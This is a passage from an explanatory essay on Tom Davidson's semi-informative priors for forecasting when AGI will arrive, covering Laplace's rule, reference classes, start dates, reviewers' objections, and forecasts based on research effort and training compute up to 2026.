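- Are the tools and staff growing? Davidson assumes that the number of AI researchers will grow by 11% a year until 2036, which would double it in less than seven years. Each calendar year then contains more work than the last. Counting trials in units of work may help, much as engineers can measure a vehicle's age in kilometres.
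- Does success need earlier steps? A crewed Moon landing was impossible before there were rockets that could reach the Moon. If AGI also needs a series of inventions, the earliest trials had almost no chance.
- Do researchers use up the easy routes first? If so, each further unit of work is less likely to succeed, and this offsets some of the growth in staff and tools.

For AGI, the growing number of people working on it and the need to complete earlier steps first suggest that the hazard rate is rising, but the easy routes are being used up, which suggests that it is falling. The answers can therefore show that a constant p is wrong without showing whether the forecast date is too early or too late.

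Anyone who can answer these questions knows more than Laplace's rule assumes. Laplace's caveat about the sunrise applies here, and Zabell shows that others who used such calculations were just as careful. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1764, warned that deductions of this kind "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". The logician Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's chief advocate in England, called the rule's probabilities minimums that other knowledge might increase. This works for the sunrise because astronomy gives extra grounds for expecting it. For AGI, knowledge of the causes could raise or lower the probability, so the rule's figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

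### Davidson's defence

Davidson agrees that AI research isn't literally a series of trials with a constant chance of success, but offers several answers to the objection. Someone who thinks AI research had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years can start counting trials in 1966, although Davidson admits that the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped that year. Another answer is to split AGI into several tasks that researchers must all complete. This makes early success very unlikely, but after 20 to 50 years of research the forecasts are within a factor of two of those from the simpler model. The multi-task model doesn't specify how many tasks are already complete, so after a few decades it assigns some probability to only a few being left.

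The most ambitious answer, in an appendix to the report, is that the framework can do without trials. In 1956 a forecaster could simply have written down a probability distribution over the total input that AGI would require, whether in years, research effort or computing power. Davidson's method supplies a family of such distributions. Let the first-trial probability, the chance assigned to the first trial before any failure, be 1/(β + 1). With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives on trial n, as judged at the start, is approximately

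$$P(n) \approx \frac{\beta}{(\beta+n)^2},$$

and the probability that it takes more than n trials is β/(β + n). Laplace's rule is the case β = 1. Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, so β is 299, which is also the median number of years that someone would have expected AGI to take. After 70 years without success, the chance of AGI in the next ten is then 10/379, or 2.6%.

Caves showed in his dispute with Gott that, once the length of the wait so far is known, a forecast depends only on the prior over total durations. A forecaster can therefore use a particular distribution without believing in a constant p, which is a good answer to the complaint that the trials are unrealistic. A critic has to show that the distribution has the wrong shape and that a better one would change the forecast substantially.

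Davidson argues that a different distribution should change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, if the forecaster keeps the same views about how hard AGI is, how to learn from failure, and how fast research inputs will grow. In all the distributions in his family, P(n) can never rise from one trial to the next. With one virtual success, it has dropped to a quarter of its initial value by the median. To see whether this matters, he calculates the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 with two alternatives in which P(n) falls more slowly or not at all. One has a constant hazard that the forecaster knows exactly and so never revises. The other gives every year the same probability, as judged in 1956.

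| First-trial probability | Davidson's distribution | Known constant hazard | Flat, Davidson's figure | Flat, given no AGI by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |

The last column corrects an error in the comparison. Davidson's figures for the flat distribution are 16 times the first-trial probability, which is the chance of AGI in those 16 years as judged in 1956. The figures for the other distributions take the 64 failures up to 2020 into account. To do the same for the flat distribution, we divide by the probability that AGI had not arrived by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this gives 0.16/0.36, or 44%, which is five times the 8.9% from Davidson's distribution.

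So the factor of two holds at Davidson's central value of 1/300 but fails at 1/100, the top of the range he favours. The flat distribution is an extreme case, because with 1/100 it makes AGI certain by the end of 2056. Davidson would accept a flat distribution only from a forecaster who had grounds for an end date.

Davidson also suggests comparing distributions that agree about the first hundred years. With β = 299, a forecaster in 1956 would give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2056. Two other distributions keep that 25% but change how the hazard develops. If it rises steadily from zero in 1956, the chance for 2021 to 2036 is 6.4%, about one and a half times the 4.2% in the table. If it is zero until the end of 2016 and constant afterwards, the chance is 11%, or 2.6 times the table's figure. Davidson accepts that his claim fails if a model singles out the years before 2036 as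 especially likely or unlikely, but he thinks nobody starting from deep uncertainty in 1956 could reasonably have done that. This is fair for his imagined forecaster, who hears only about research inputs and continued failure, but someone who has also watched AI systems improve since 2016 has more evidence to use.

Evidence from hard drives gives some support to Davidson's emphasis on inputs. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, tested lifetime models on 504,624 drives. Accounting for differences between drive models improved the forecasts about 4.3 times as much as using a more flexible lifetime curve. But the choice of curve mattered more over long periods. Lifetime models with similar three-year forecasts differed by up to 18 percentage points in the predicted share of drives lasting fifteen years. Only 2%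 of the recorded operating time came from drives more than eight years old. AGI forecasts also extend decades ahead, with no recorded arrivals to constrain the curve.

The objection that technology improves therefore still applies despite the defence, but in a different form. In Davidson's framework, improvement mostly affects the forecast through the number of trials in a year. He finds that counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years can raise the chance of AGI by 2036 by a factor of two to four. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 has an even larger effect, increasing the calendar-year forecast in the table from 1.5% to 8.9%.

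## Setting the starting probability from comparable projects

The first-trial probability is the chance of success that a forecaster should have assigned to the first trial before AI research began, so forecasters cannot estimate it from the record of that research. Davidson estimates it from the histories of other ambitious projects and from common sense, and calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior. It uses more information than Laplace's uniform prior, but leaves out how AI systems work and how good they have become.

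### Four choices and a formula

To make such a forecast, someone has to choose:

- the first-trial probability, written 1/N
- the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate
- the start time, after which failures count as evidence
- the trial, which is a calendar year throughout this section, though research effort and computing power are alternatives

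Laplace's rule is the case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success. Davidson keeps Laplace's one imaginary success but adds many more imaginary failures. With N = 300 and v = 1, a forecaster in 1956 reasons as if they had already watched 300 trials and seen one succeed. In general there are vN imaginary trials, of which v succeed, so after n real failures the next trial succeeds with probability

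$$\frac{v}{vN+n} = \frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

With one virtual success, the chance that the next m trials all fail after n failures is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). Before any failures, this chance falls to one half at m = N − 1, so the median wait is N − 1 trials. The median wait is much easier to think about than the chance of success in the first year.

Davidson's central choice of starting probability is 1/300 when each trial is a calendar year, with one virtual success and a start in 1956. This gives the forecasts already mentioned, which are 4.2% for 2021 to 2036 and, after seventy years without AGI, 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten years. From that same seventy-year point, the chance of AGI reaches one half after 369 years, in 2395.

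The seventy failures change the estimate surprisingly little here. They lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth, whereas under Laplace's rule it drops from 1/2 to 1/72. Someone who expected to wait for centuries has no reason to be surprised by seven decades without success. So when a forecaster gives AGI less than a 1% chance by 2036, nearly all of that scepticism must come from what they would have believed in 1956. Davidson draws the same conclusion about the familiar argument that people have tried for ages and failed. The failures constrain optimistic forecasts more. With one virtual success, the formula can't give more than 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years, however high the first-trial probability.

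### How firmly to hold the estimate

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of research then fails. The estimate for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1100 with a tenth of one.

Davidson chooses between these by asking how surprising the century of failure would be. If the yearly chance were 1/100, a hundred years of failure would happen 37% of the time. That is mildly surprising, so the estimate should fall noticeably, but not by a factor of eleven. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. A higher value would make sense if AGI closely resembled a group of past projects that had all proved about equally difficult, but nobody has found such a group.

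Within his preferred range, the number of virtual successes hardly affects the near-term forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 4.2% with one virtual success and 3.6% with half a virtual success. The number has a larger effect on the chance of a very long wait. The chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is about 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half.

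The framework also keeps the forecast from depending on whether trials are years or months, provided the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to the length of the trial. Suppose someone thinks in 1956 that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. This requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2161 with monthly trials. After 70 years of failure, both give a 3.8% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

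### Four groups of comparable projects

The same arithmetic turns a historical success rate into a first-trial probability. If a share q of comparable projects succeed within T years, then with one virtual success

$$N - 1 = T\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If a quarter of comparable projects succeed within 20 years, for example, N − 1 is 60 and the first-trial probability is 1/61. The hard part is deciding which projects are comparable. Davidson uses four reference classes. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains that he deliberately mixed classes that suggest high probabilities with classes that suggest low ones.

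He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. Such fields have done well over the past few centuries in areas such as medicine, communication and energy. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Taken literally, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 6.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

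But the list includes only projects that succeeded. If three other projects had failed for every one on it, only about an eighth of all such projects would have succeeded within 75 years, and the same formula would give 1/526. Davidson tries to allow for this selection with a cautious estimate of 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within 100 years. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, which means a 50% chance within 50 years. He also sets a floor of 1/3000, because anything lower would give a well-funded field less than about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims within 100 years.

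Davidson derives an upper limit on the first-trial probability from the technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. AGI is one of several that could transform society, and a method that gave each of them a generous probability would predict implausibly many transformations. He supposes that there are ten such technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, which implies a first-trial probability below 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit falls to 1/300. Half a technology per decade from ten candidates is about 1/200 a year for each. A project that started at 1/100 would reach that level after a century of failure, so the figures are consistent if researchers have been working on the typical candidate for about that long. Davidson puts little trust in the exact numbers, understandably, since both the list of ten and the expected number of arrivals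 are guesses.

Another ceiling comes from past technologies that transformed work and society, because AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind. Davidson assumes that two such transformations have occurred and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives a ceiling of 1/130. He concedes that very few developments, and possibly none, have had an impact comparable to AGI's.

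With so few events, the ceiling allows a wide range of probabilities. *The next technological revolution could come this century* builds a prior mainly from the dates of the rise of *Homo sapiens*, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution, and finds the record consistent with another revolution before 2100. That finding is compatible with the ceiling, because a constant chance of 1/130 a year adds up to 44% between 2027 and 2100.

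Mathematical conjectures have the best data of the four classes. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson considers this class the least informative, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036 |
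|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Ambitious technologies, optimistic estimate | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | Ceiling from technologies attempted in 2020 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/130 | Ceiling from past transformative technologies | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | Ambitious technologies, cautious estimate | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1.5% | 0.9% |
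| 1/3000 | Floor from ambitious technologies | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The forecasts for 2021 to 2036 in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than twenty. No plausible change in the number of virtual successes has nearly as large an effect.

### From several bounds to one number

Davidson combines these figures by judgement. He prefers the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leans towards the higher end, and gives 1/300, "perhaps higher", as his best guess. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

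The choice of 1/300 looks slightly low given his own evidence. It is both the cautious estimate from the class he trusts most and the stricter of the two ceilings from technologies attempted in 2020, and the conjectures suggest a higher value. A first-trial probability of 1/200 would fit the table about as well and would raise the forecast for the next ten years from 2.6% to 3.6%. He has acknowledged, in an online discussion of his work, that knowing about the decades of failure may have influenced his range. If it did, he has counted those failures twice and the range is too low.

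Considering that AGI might be impossible helps guard against setting the first-trial probability too high. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and 80% to a semi-informative prior. Each year without AGI would then raise the probability that it is impossible. By 2020, that probability would have risen to only 23% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 52% with 1/20 and 67% with 1/10. Davidson finds the larger increases implausible and takes them as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak one to stay below 1/100.

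The terminology can cause mistakes. Epoch AI's guide to the framework gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his forecast for AGI by 2036, which is based on a first-trial probability of 1/300, or 0.33%. Using 4% as the starting value would give a 15% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

### When to start counting

The usual starting point is the Dartmouth conference of 1956, but a forecaster could also choose about 1945, when the first digital computers were built, or about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. A forecaster who thinks AGI was out of reach without enough computing power might choose 2000, when a machine with roughly the processing power of a human brain first became available for about a billion dollars. People have been trying to automate their work since the earliest societies,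 which might suggest 5000 BC.

Davidson calculates the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 for each of these dates:

| Start time | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC, all years equal | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

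The choice among the three modern start dates matters only if the first-trial probability is high, because a few decades of failure barely change a low estimate. Only a high first-trial probability combined with a late start date gives a high probability of AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/50 and a start in 2000, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 19%.

Starting in 5000 BC adds nearly seven thousand failures and reduces every forecast to about 0.2%. This is absurd because it assumes that a year in the Bronze Age had the same chance of producing AGI as a year of modern research. Davidson therefore gives each ancient year a smaller weight, based on world population, economic growth or technological progress (measured by growth in French output per person). He sets the average weight of the years from 1956 to 2020 at one. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then amounts to 168, 220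 or 139 trials, depending on the measure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years becomes 1.7% to 1.9%, instead of 2.6%.

Starting the count earlier has the same effect as choosing a lower first-trial probability. With one virtual success, the formula depends only on the sum N + n, so virtual failures lower the estimate as much as observed ones. A forecaster who starts at 1/100 in 5000 BC and counts 139 weighted failures by 1956 reaches an estimate of 1/239. A forecaster who chose 1/239 in 1956 would make identical forecasts from then on.

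The weights also undermine the assumption of a constant yearly chance, because the reason for giving 500 BC less weight than 1990 would justify giving 1957 less weight than 2026. Davidson deals with this difference by counting research effort or computing power instead of years.

### The reviewers' objections

Some of the academics who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report suggested other reference classes. One was very old human ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these. Other suggestions were hard business problems and the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation. Davidson lists the suggestions but says he doesn't know what first-trial probabilities they would give.

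The old ambitions would surely give a lower number. He prefers his own class because most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible and a serious field is working on it, neither of which was true of teleportation. This is a fair reason to give the old ambitions less weight, but the answer still depends heavily on the choice of class, and he chose his four partly because he could extract numbers from them.

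It is also hard to say when a project's first trial took place. One suggested example was powered flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, a wait of more than two thousand years. The wait was four years if counted from the Wrights' first experiments in 1899. A median of 2,000 years would give AGI a 0.5% chance in the next ten years, and a median of four years would give 12%. The 75-year median for ambitious technologies depends on similar decisions about when each effort became serious.

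No one could have built AGI in 1957, so treating that year as a literal first trial makes little sense. But a forecaster who uses Davidson's method doesn't have to believe that AGI had a 1/300 chance of being built that year. The forecaster can choose the first-trial probability to give a sensible total over fifty or a hundred years, and use it only to fix the curve.

The economist Robin Hanson was less satisfied with the curve. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), he complained that key assumptions were scattered through the paper. He also thought that so simple a model was safer for estimating a median than for estimating the chance of an early arrival, where errors in the curve's shape matter most. The forecast for 2036 concerns an early arrival, because with a first-trial probability of 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI only a 21% chance of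 arriving by then. The alternatives with rising hazards partly support Hanson's concern, since they matched Davidson's curve over the first century as a whole but gave up to 2.6 times his probability for 2021 to 2036.

Two other reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, thought that the precision of the final figure concealed how vague and subjective the inputs were. They raised the view that the evidence doesn't justify any exact probability, and that a forecaster should hold a set of probabilities instead. For first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, that set would run from 0.9% to 5.6% for the next ten years, and no value in it would count as the best guess. Davidson agrees about the precision and says that only the first significant figure of his results is meaningful.

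The computer scientist Joseph Halpern made the related point that a single probability doesn't show how much someone knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half for heads, though a cautious person might bet on them differently. Halpern would keep several distributions, give each a weight, and choose actions by their possible regret, which is how much worse they turn out than the best available choice.

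In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which investing in AI safety research has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 in either case. Four of five equally weighted distributions imply that AGI is far away, and the fifth implies that it is near. The average payoff is 0.6 for investing and 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises the average doesn't invest. But the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who wants to limit regret invests.

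He defended the single probability as the simplest starting point and as suitable for people who maximise expected value. That seems right for a forecast. The objection is stronger when someone uses the forecast to decide what to do, because the average of several distributions no longer shows that one of them implied AGI was near.

Halpern also expected others to think of factors missing from the model, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Either would change the chance of success from one year to the next. Davidson accepted this and described his results as one perspective on the question.

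The largest omission, a deliberate one, is that Davidson's imagined forecaster never sees what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The omitted evidence now suggests that the forecasts are too low. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that Demis Hassabis spoke of AGI in "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024, and by June 2026 thought it only a few years away. The article considers the heads of AI companies too optimistic but finds a serious case for AGI by 2030.

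A semi-informative prior is meant to be updated on such evidence. To raise the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. If the forecaster starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the evidence has to be only 17 times as likely.

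## Counting research effort or computing power instead of years

The forecasts so far count only years and leave out what Davidson's imagined forecaster learns about the field's staff and computing power. If each trial is instead a unit of research effort or computing power, a busy year contains more trials than a quiet one, so the chance of AGI per year can rise while the chance per trial stays the same.

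### Changing the clock

The clock is the quantity in which a forecaster counts trials. Let U be the total on that clock since the start, for example all the researcher-years the field has put in, and suppose that every equal addition to U has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The continuous version of Laplace's rule gives T/(T + t) as the probability of t more years without success after T years of failure. Its derivation works for any quantity that accumulates. With one virtual success and no other prior, the probability that AGI has still not arrived when the total has grown from U to U′ is therefore

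$$P(\text{no arrival}) = \frac{U}{U'}.$$

Doubling the total gives AGI an even chance of arriving, whether the doubling takes a century or a year.

If λ is the chance of success per unit of input and the field adds u(t) units a year, the underlying hazard is λu(t) a year. It is constant per unit of input, but changes from year to year unless the field stays the same size. After averaging over λ, the forecaster's hazard is u(t)/U(t), the yearly growth rate of total input U(t). In a field of constant size, this is 1/T after T years, so it falls every year, as before. In a field that grows exponentially, it stays level because the extra trials each year offset the drop in the forecaster's estimate of λ as failures accumulate.

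A forecaster who starts from a first-trial probability can include it by adding an amount B to both totals, which gives (B + U)/(B + U′). Before work began, the forecaster would have given a total input of B an even chance of being enough.

### Equal chances per researcher-year or per 1% of effort

Suppose research effort has grown continuously at 11% a year for 70 years and keeps doing so. Cumulative effort then triples in the next ten years, since e^1.1 is about 3. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success, Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 probability of no AGI in those ten years, and so a 67% chance of AGI.

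If every 1% increase in total effort has the same chance of producing AGI, and total effort grows exponentially, then each year contains the same number of 1% increases. Counting them therefore gives the same result as counting years, and the chance of AGI is again 12.5%. Davidson also considers an intermediate option, in which the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers working that year.

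| What has a constant chance of success | AGI in the next ten years, no other prior |
|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 67% |
| A 1% increase in the researchers working in a given year | 23% |
| A 1% increase in all research effort so far | 12.5% |

The 23% assumes that the field began with one researcher. All three rows describe the same field with the same growth, so the forecast depends on whether the millionth researcher-year counts as much as the thousandth.

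Davidson prefers the last row, and his argument starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\varphi}.$$

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects current research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, the remaining discoveries are harder to make. For any φ below 1, the solution is

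$$A = kR^{1/(1-\varphi)},$$

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is a constant. A 1% increase in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. With φ = 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of R, and 1% more effort gives 2.01% more technology.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1, the rate of improvement would have risen with the number of researchers.

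To get from technology to AGI, Davidson also assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI. He says this assumption is not trivial, but defends it on the grounds that we don't know even roughly how many times better the technology must become, and that each 1% step seems to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress.

Jones's model alone doesn't rule out the high forecast. If equal absolute increases in A had equal chances instead, the ten-year forecast would be 42% with φ = −1, 67% with φ = 0 and 89% with φ = 0.5. Most of the difference between 12.5% and 67% therefore comes from the added assumption, which has much less supporting evidence than the claim about φ.

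Davidson also objects that counting researcher-years equally makes a forecaster too stubborn. After a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without AGI, the forecaster would be as confident as ever of AGI arriving in the next year, because u/U stays at 11% a year for as long as the growth lasts. The forecaster in 1956 would also have had to put most of the probability within a few decades, which Davidson considers unreasonable for someone so uncertain about how hard AGI is.

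The 67% also depends on having no other prior. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2056, as a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year implies. If every researcher-year has an equal chance of producing AGI and effort grows at 11% a year, the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 is 2.4%, slightly less than the 2.6% from counting years. It rises to 6.7% in the following decade and 17% in the one after that. When the total for the century is fixed, counting researcher-years equally moves probability towards the end of the century, and in this case it barely changes the chance for the next ten years.

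### Davidson's forecast from research effort

Davidson didn't have data on how many researcher-years ambitious technologies usually take, so he converted his estimate from calendar years to researcher-years. He assumed that a typical field has a 1/300 chance of success each year and grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. A field growing faster than that gets through more trials each year, so its chance of success goes up.

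His preferred growth rate for AI research is about 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers, which rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years. At that rate, each year of AI research contains as many 1% increases as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as 159 failures and the next 16 years as 40 trials, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. This is his central estimate for research effort, nearly twice the 4.2% from counting years. For the ten years from the end of 2026, the same method gives 5.0%, compared with 2.6% from counting years.

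Davidson found estimates of the growth rate from 3% to 21% a year, which give forecasts of a 3.2% to 11% chance of AGI by 2036. The central forecast of 8% falls to 5.1% if typical fields grow at 8.6%. It rises to 10% if the count starts in 2000, because the count then includes fewer failures.

If research effort has grown at a steady rate since 1956, this method can't give more than a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years, however fast that rate is, because faster steady growth increases future trials and past failures in the same proportion. The chance can exceed that limit only if the growth rate rises. 80,000 Hours reports that the number of machine-learning papers published each year has doubled about every two years. If research effort grew that fast for the next ten years, after seventy years of growth at 11% a year, the chance of AGI would be about 24% with no other prior. Papers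 are a rough measure of effort, and the acceleration is easier to see in computing power.

### Davidson's forecast from computing power

When trials are defined by computing power, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred to use the total computation for all AI research, but thought that total harder to measure and forecast. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers.

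He starts counting from the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 factors of ten. The largest training run (the computation that produces a model from data) at that point was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. Spending that much instead of one dollar adds another 6.7 factors of ten, for a total of 17.7.

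For 2036, he assumes that the price of computation will have fallen by another two factors of ten. In the cautious case, the largest run costs $100 million, which adds 1.3 factors of ten to give 3.3. In the aggressive case it costs $100 billion, for a total of 6.3. With one virtual success and no other prior, the chances of AGI by the end of 2036 are

$$\frac{3.3}{17.7+3.3} = 16\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{6.3}{17.7+6.3} = 26\%.$$

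These match the highest figures in Davidson's two tables for this method. The second table's heading again gives spending as $100 million, but the calculation shows that the table's figures assume $100 billion, as his text says.

The starting point of one dollar is arbitrary and affects the forecasts somewhat. Starting at a thousand dollars would exclude three tenfold increases from the past record and raise the two forecasts to 19% and 30%.

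His lower figures include a prior converted from the calendar-year estimate. He bases the conversion between research effort and computing power on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings, while total research effort roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research effort as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year then corresponds to an even chance of AGI after about 27 tenfold increases in computing power, and the forecasts fall to 7% in the cautious case and 13% in the aggressive one.

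Davidson also tries priors based on biology. One gives AGI a 50% chance by 10²⁴ FLOP, his estimate of the computation in a human brain over the first thirty years of life. Another gives it a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, and starts counting only at 10²¹ FLOP. He doesn't literally believe either hypothesis. His central estimate for computing power, 15%, averages the forecasts from three priors based on biology and the one converted from the calendar-year estimate. He weights these four equally, and also gives equal weight to the two spending cases.

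### The cautious case for 2036 has nearly arrived

Davidson's cautious case implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. By that estimate, the largest run has already grown by 3.2 of the 3.3 orders of magnitude that the cautious case allowed over the 16 years to 2036.

Training computation has grown faster than even the aggressive case assumed. The two cases correspond to the largest run growing 1.6-fold and 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. He also expected the computation that a dollar buys to grow by about a third each year, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. Most of the difference, though, comes from spending. Anthropic, which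 makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than $100 million a day, although it pays for much more than training runs.

If Davidson's forecaster had known in 2020 that this growth was coming, the formula with no other prior would have given a 15% chance of AGI arriving during it. AGI, as he defines it, didn't arrive, so the growth that accounted for almost all of the 16% in the cautious case has already happened without producing it. That has lowered the chance of AGI arriving during the next factor of ten only slightly, from 5.4% to 4.6%. The forecast for 2036 now depends mainly on how many more factors of ten there will be by then.

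| Growth of the largest run from the end of 2026 | Largest run by the end of 2036 (FLOP) | AGI by then, no other prior | AGI by then, prior from 1/300 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the cautious case | 7 × 10²⁶ | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Fivefold a year for two years, then 1.5-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ | 12% | 5.5% |
| Reaches the aggressive case | 7 × 10²⁹ | 13% | 6.1% |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 5 × 10³³ | 25% | 13% |

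Reaching the cautious level early raises the forecast for 2036 if the growth continues, and lowers it if the growth was a burst that is about to end.

The growth since 2020 also provides evidence about the returns to computing power. If every equal addition to the size of the largest training run had the same chance of producing AGI, and the forecaster had no other prior, the chance of not reaching AGI during the 1,600-fold growth since GPT-3 would have been only 1 in 1,600. A forecaster could keep this assumption by adopting a prior that puts AGI far beyond today's runs, but would then have no reason to expect it soon.

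### Why the yearly odds might peak

When forecasters count computing power instead of years, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how fast computing power is growing. Let g be the number of factors of ten by which the field's computing power grows per year, and G the number by which it has grown since 1956. With no other prior, the forecaster's hazard is g/G. G changes slowly, so when growth slows, the hazard falls almost in proportion, even though the machines are larger than ever.

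In the second row of the table, the chance of AGI is 3.2% in 2027 and 3.1% in 2028. The chance drops to 0.8% in 2029, when growth slows from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year. More than half of the chance for the decade falls in the first two years.

80,000 Hours makes this argument without the formula. It doubts that AGI is about equally likely in each of the next few five-year periods, because the computing power and labour behind AI are growing unusually fast now and can't keep growing this fast. If AI that can contribute to AI research doesn't arrive by about 2028 to 2032, it expects the annual probability to fall substantially. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have made similar arguments.

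The limits that 80,000 Hours describes are mostly physical. TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, already devotes around half of its most advanced production capacity to them. Once that share doubles, output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. From 2029, ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year. Electricity is another limit, since AI chips may use 4% of the US supply by 2028 and another tenfold increase would take 40%.

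Research staff may also run short. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and few fields could find enough qualified people to repeat such tenfold growth many times. 80,000 Hours thinks this growth can last until the end of the decade. It estimates that if growth in computing power and staff both slow, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

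The argument depends on proportional returns. If each unit of computation instead had the same chance of success, the underlying hazard would stay at its highest level as long as labs kept all their chips running, even if they bought no more. The forecaster's estimate of the hazard would still fall, but only as further failures accumulated. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, Davidson's researcher-year model, which assumes proportional returns, gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. Counting calendar years with the same first-trial probability makes that chance less than 0.1%. A forecaster who finds 41% absurd has reason to doubt that the chance of success per researcher-year falls as steeply as the model assumes.

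The slowdown argument concerns when the yearly odds are highest, and gives no reason by itself to think that they are high. In the example above, they peak at about 3%. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects arriving in the next few years, but that much higher figure comes from evidence about what AI systems can already do.

### Spending and chip supply in 2026

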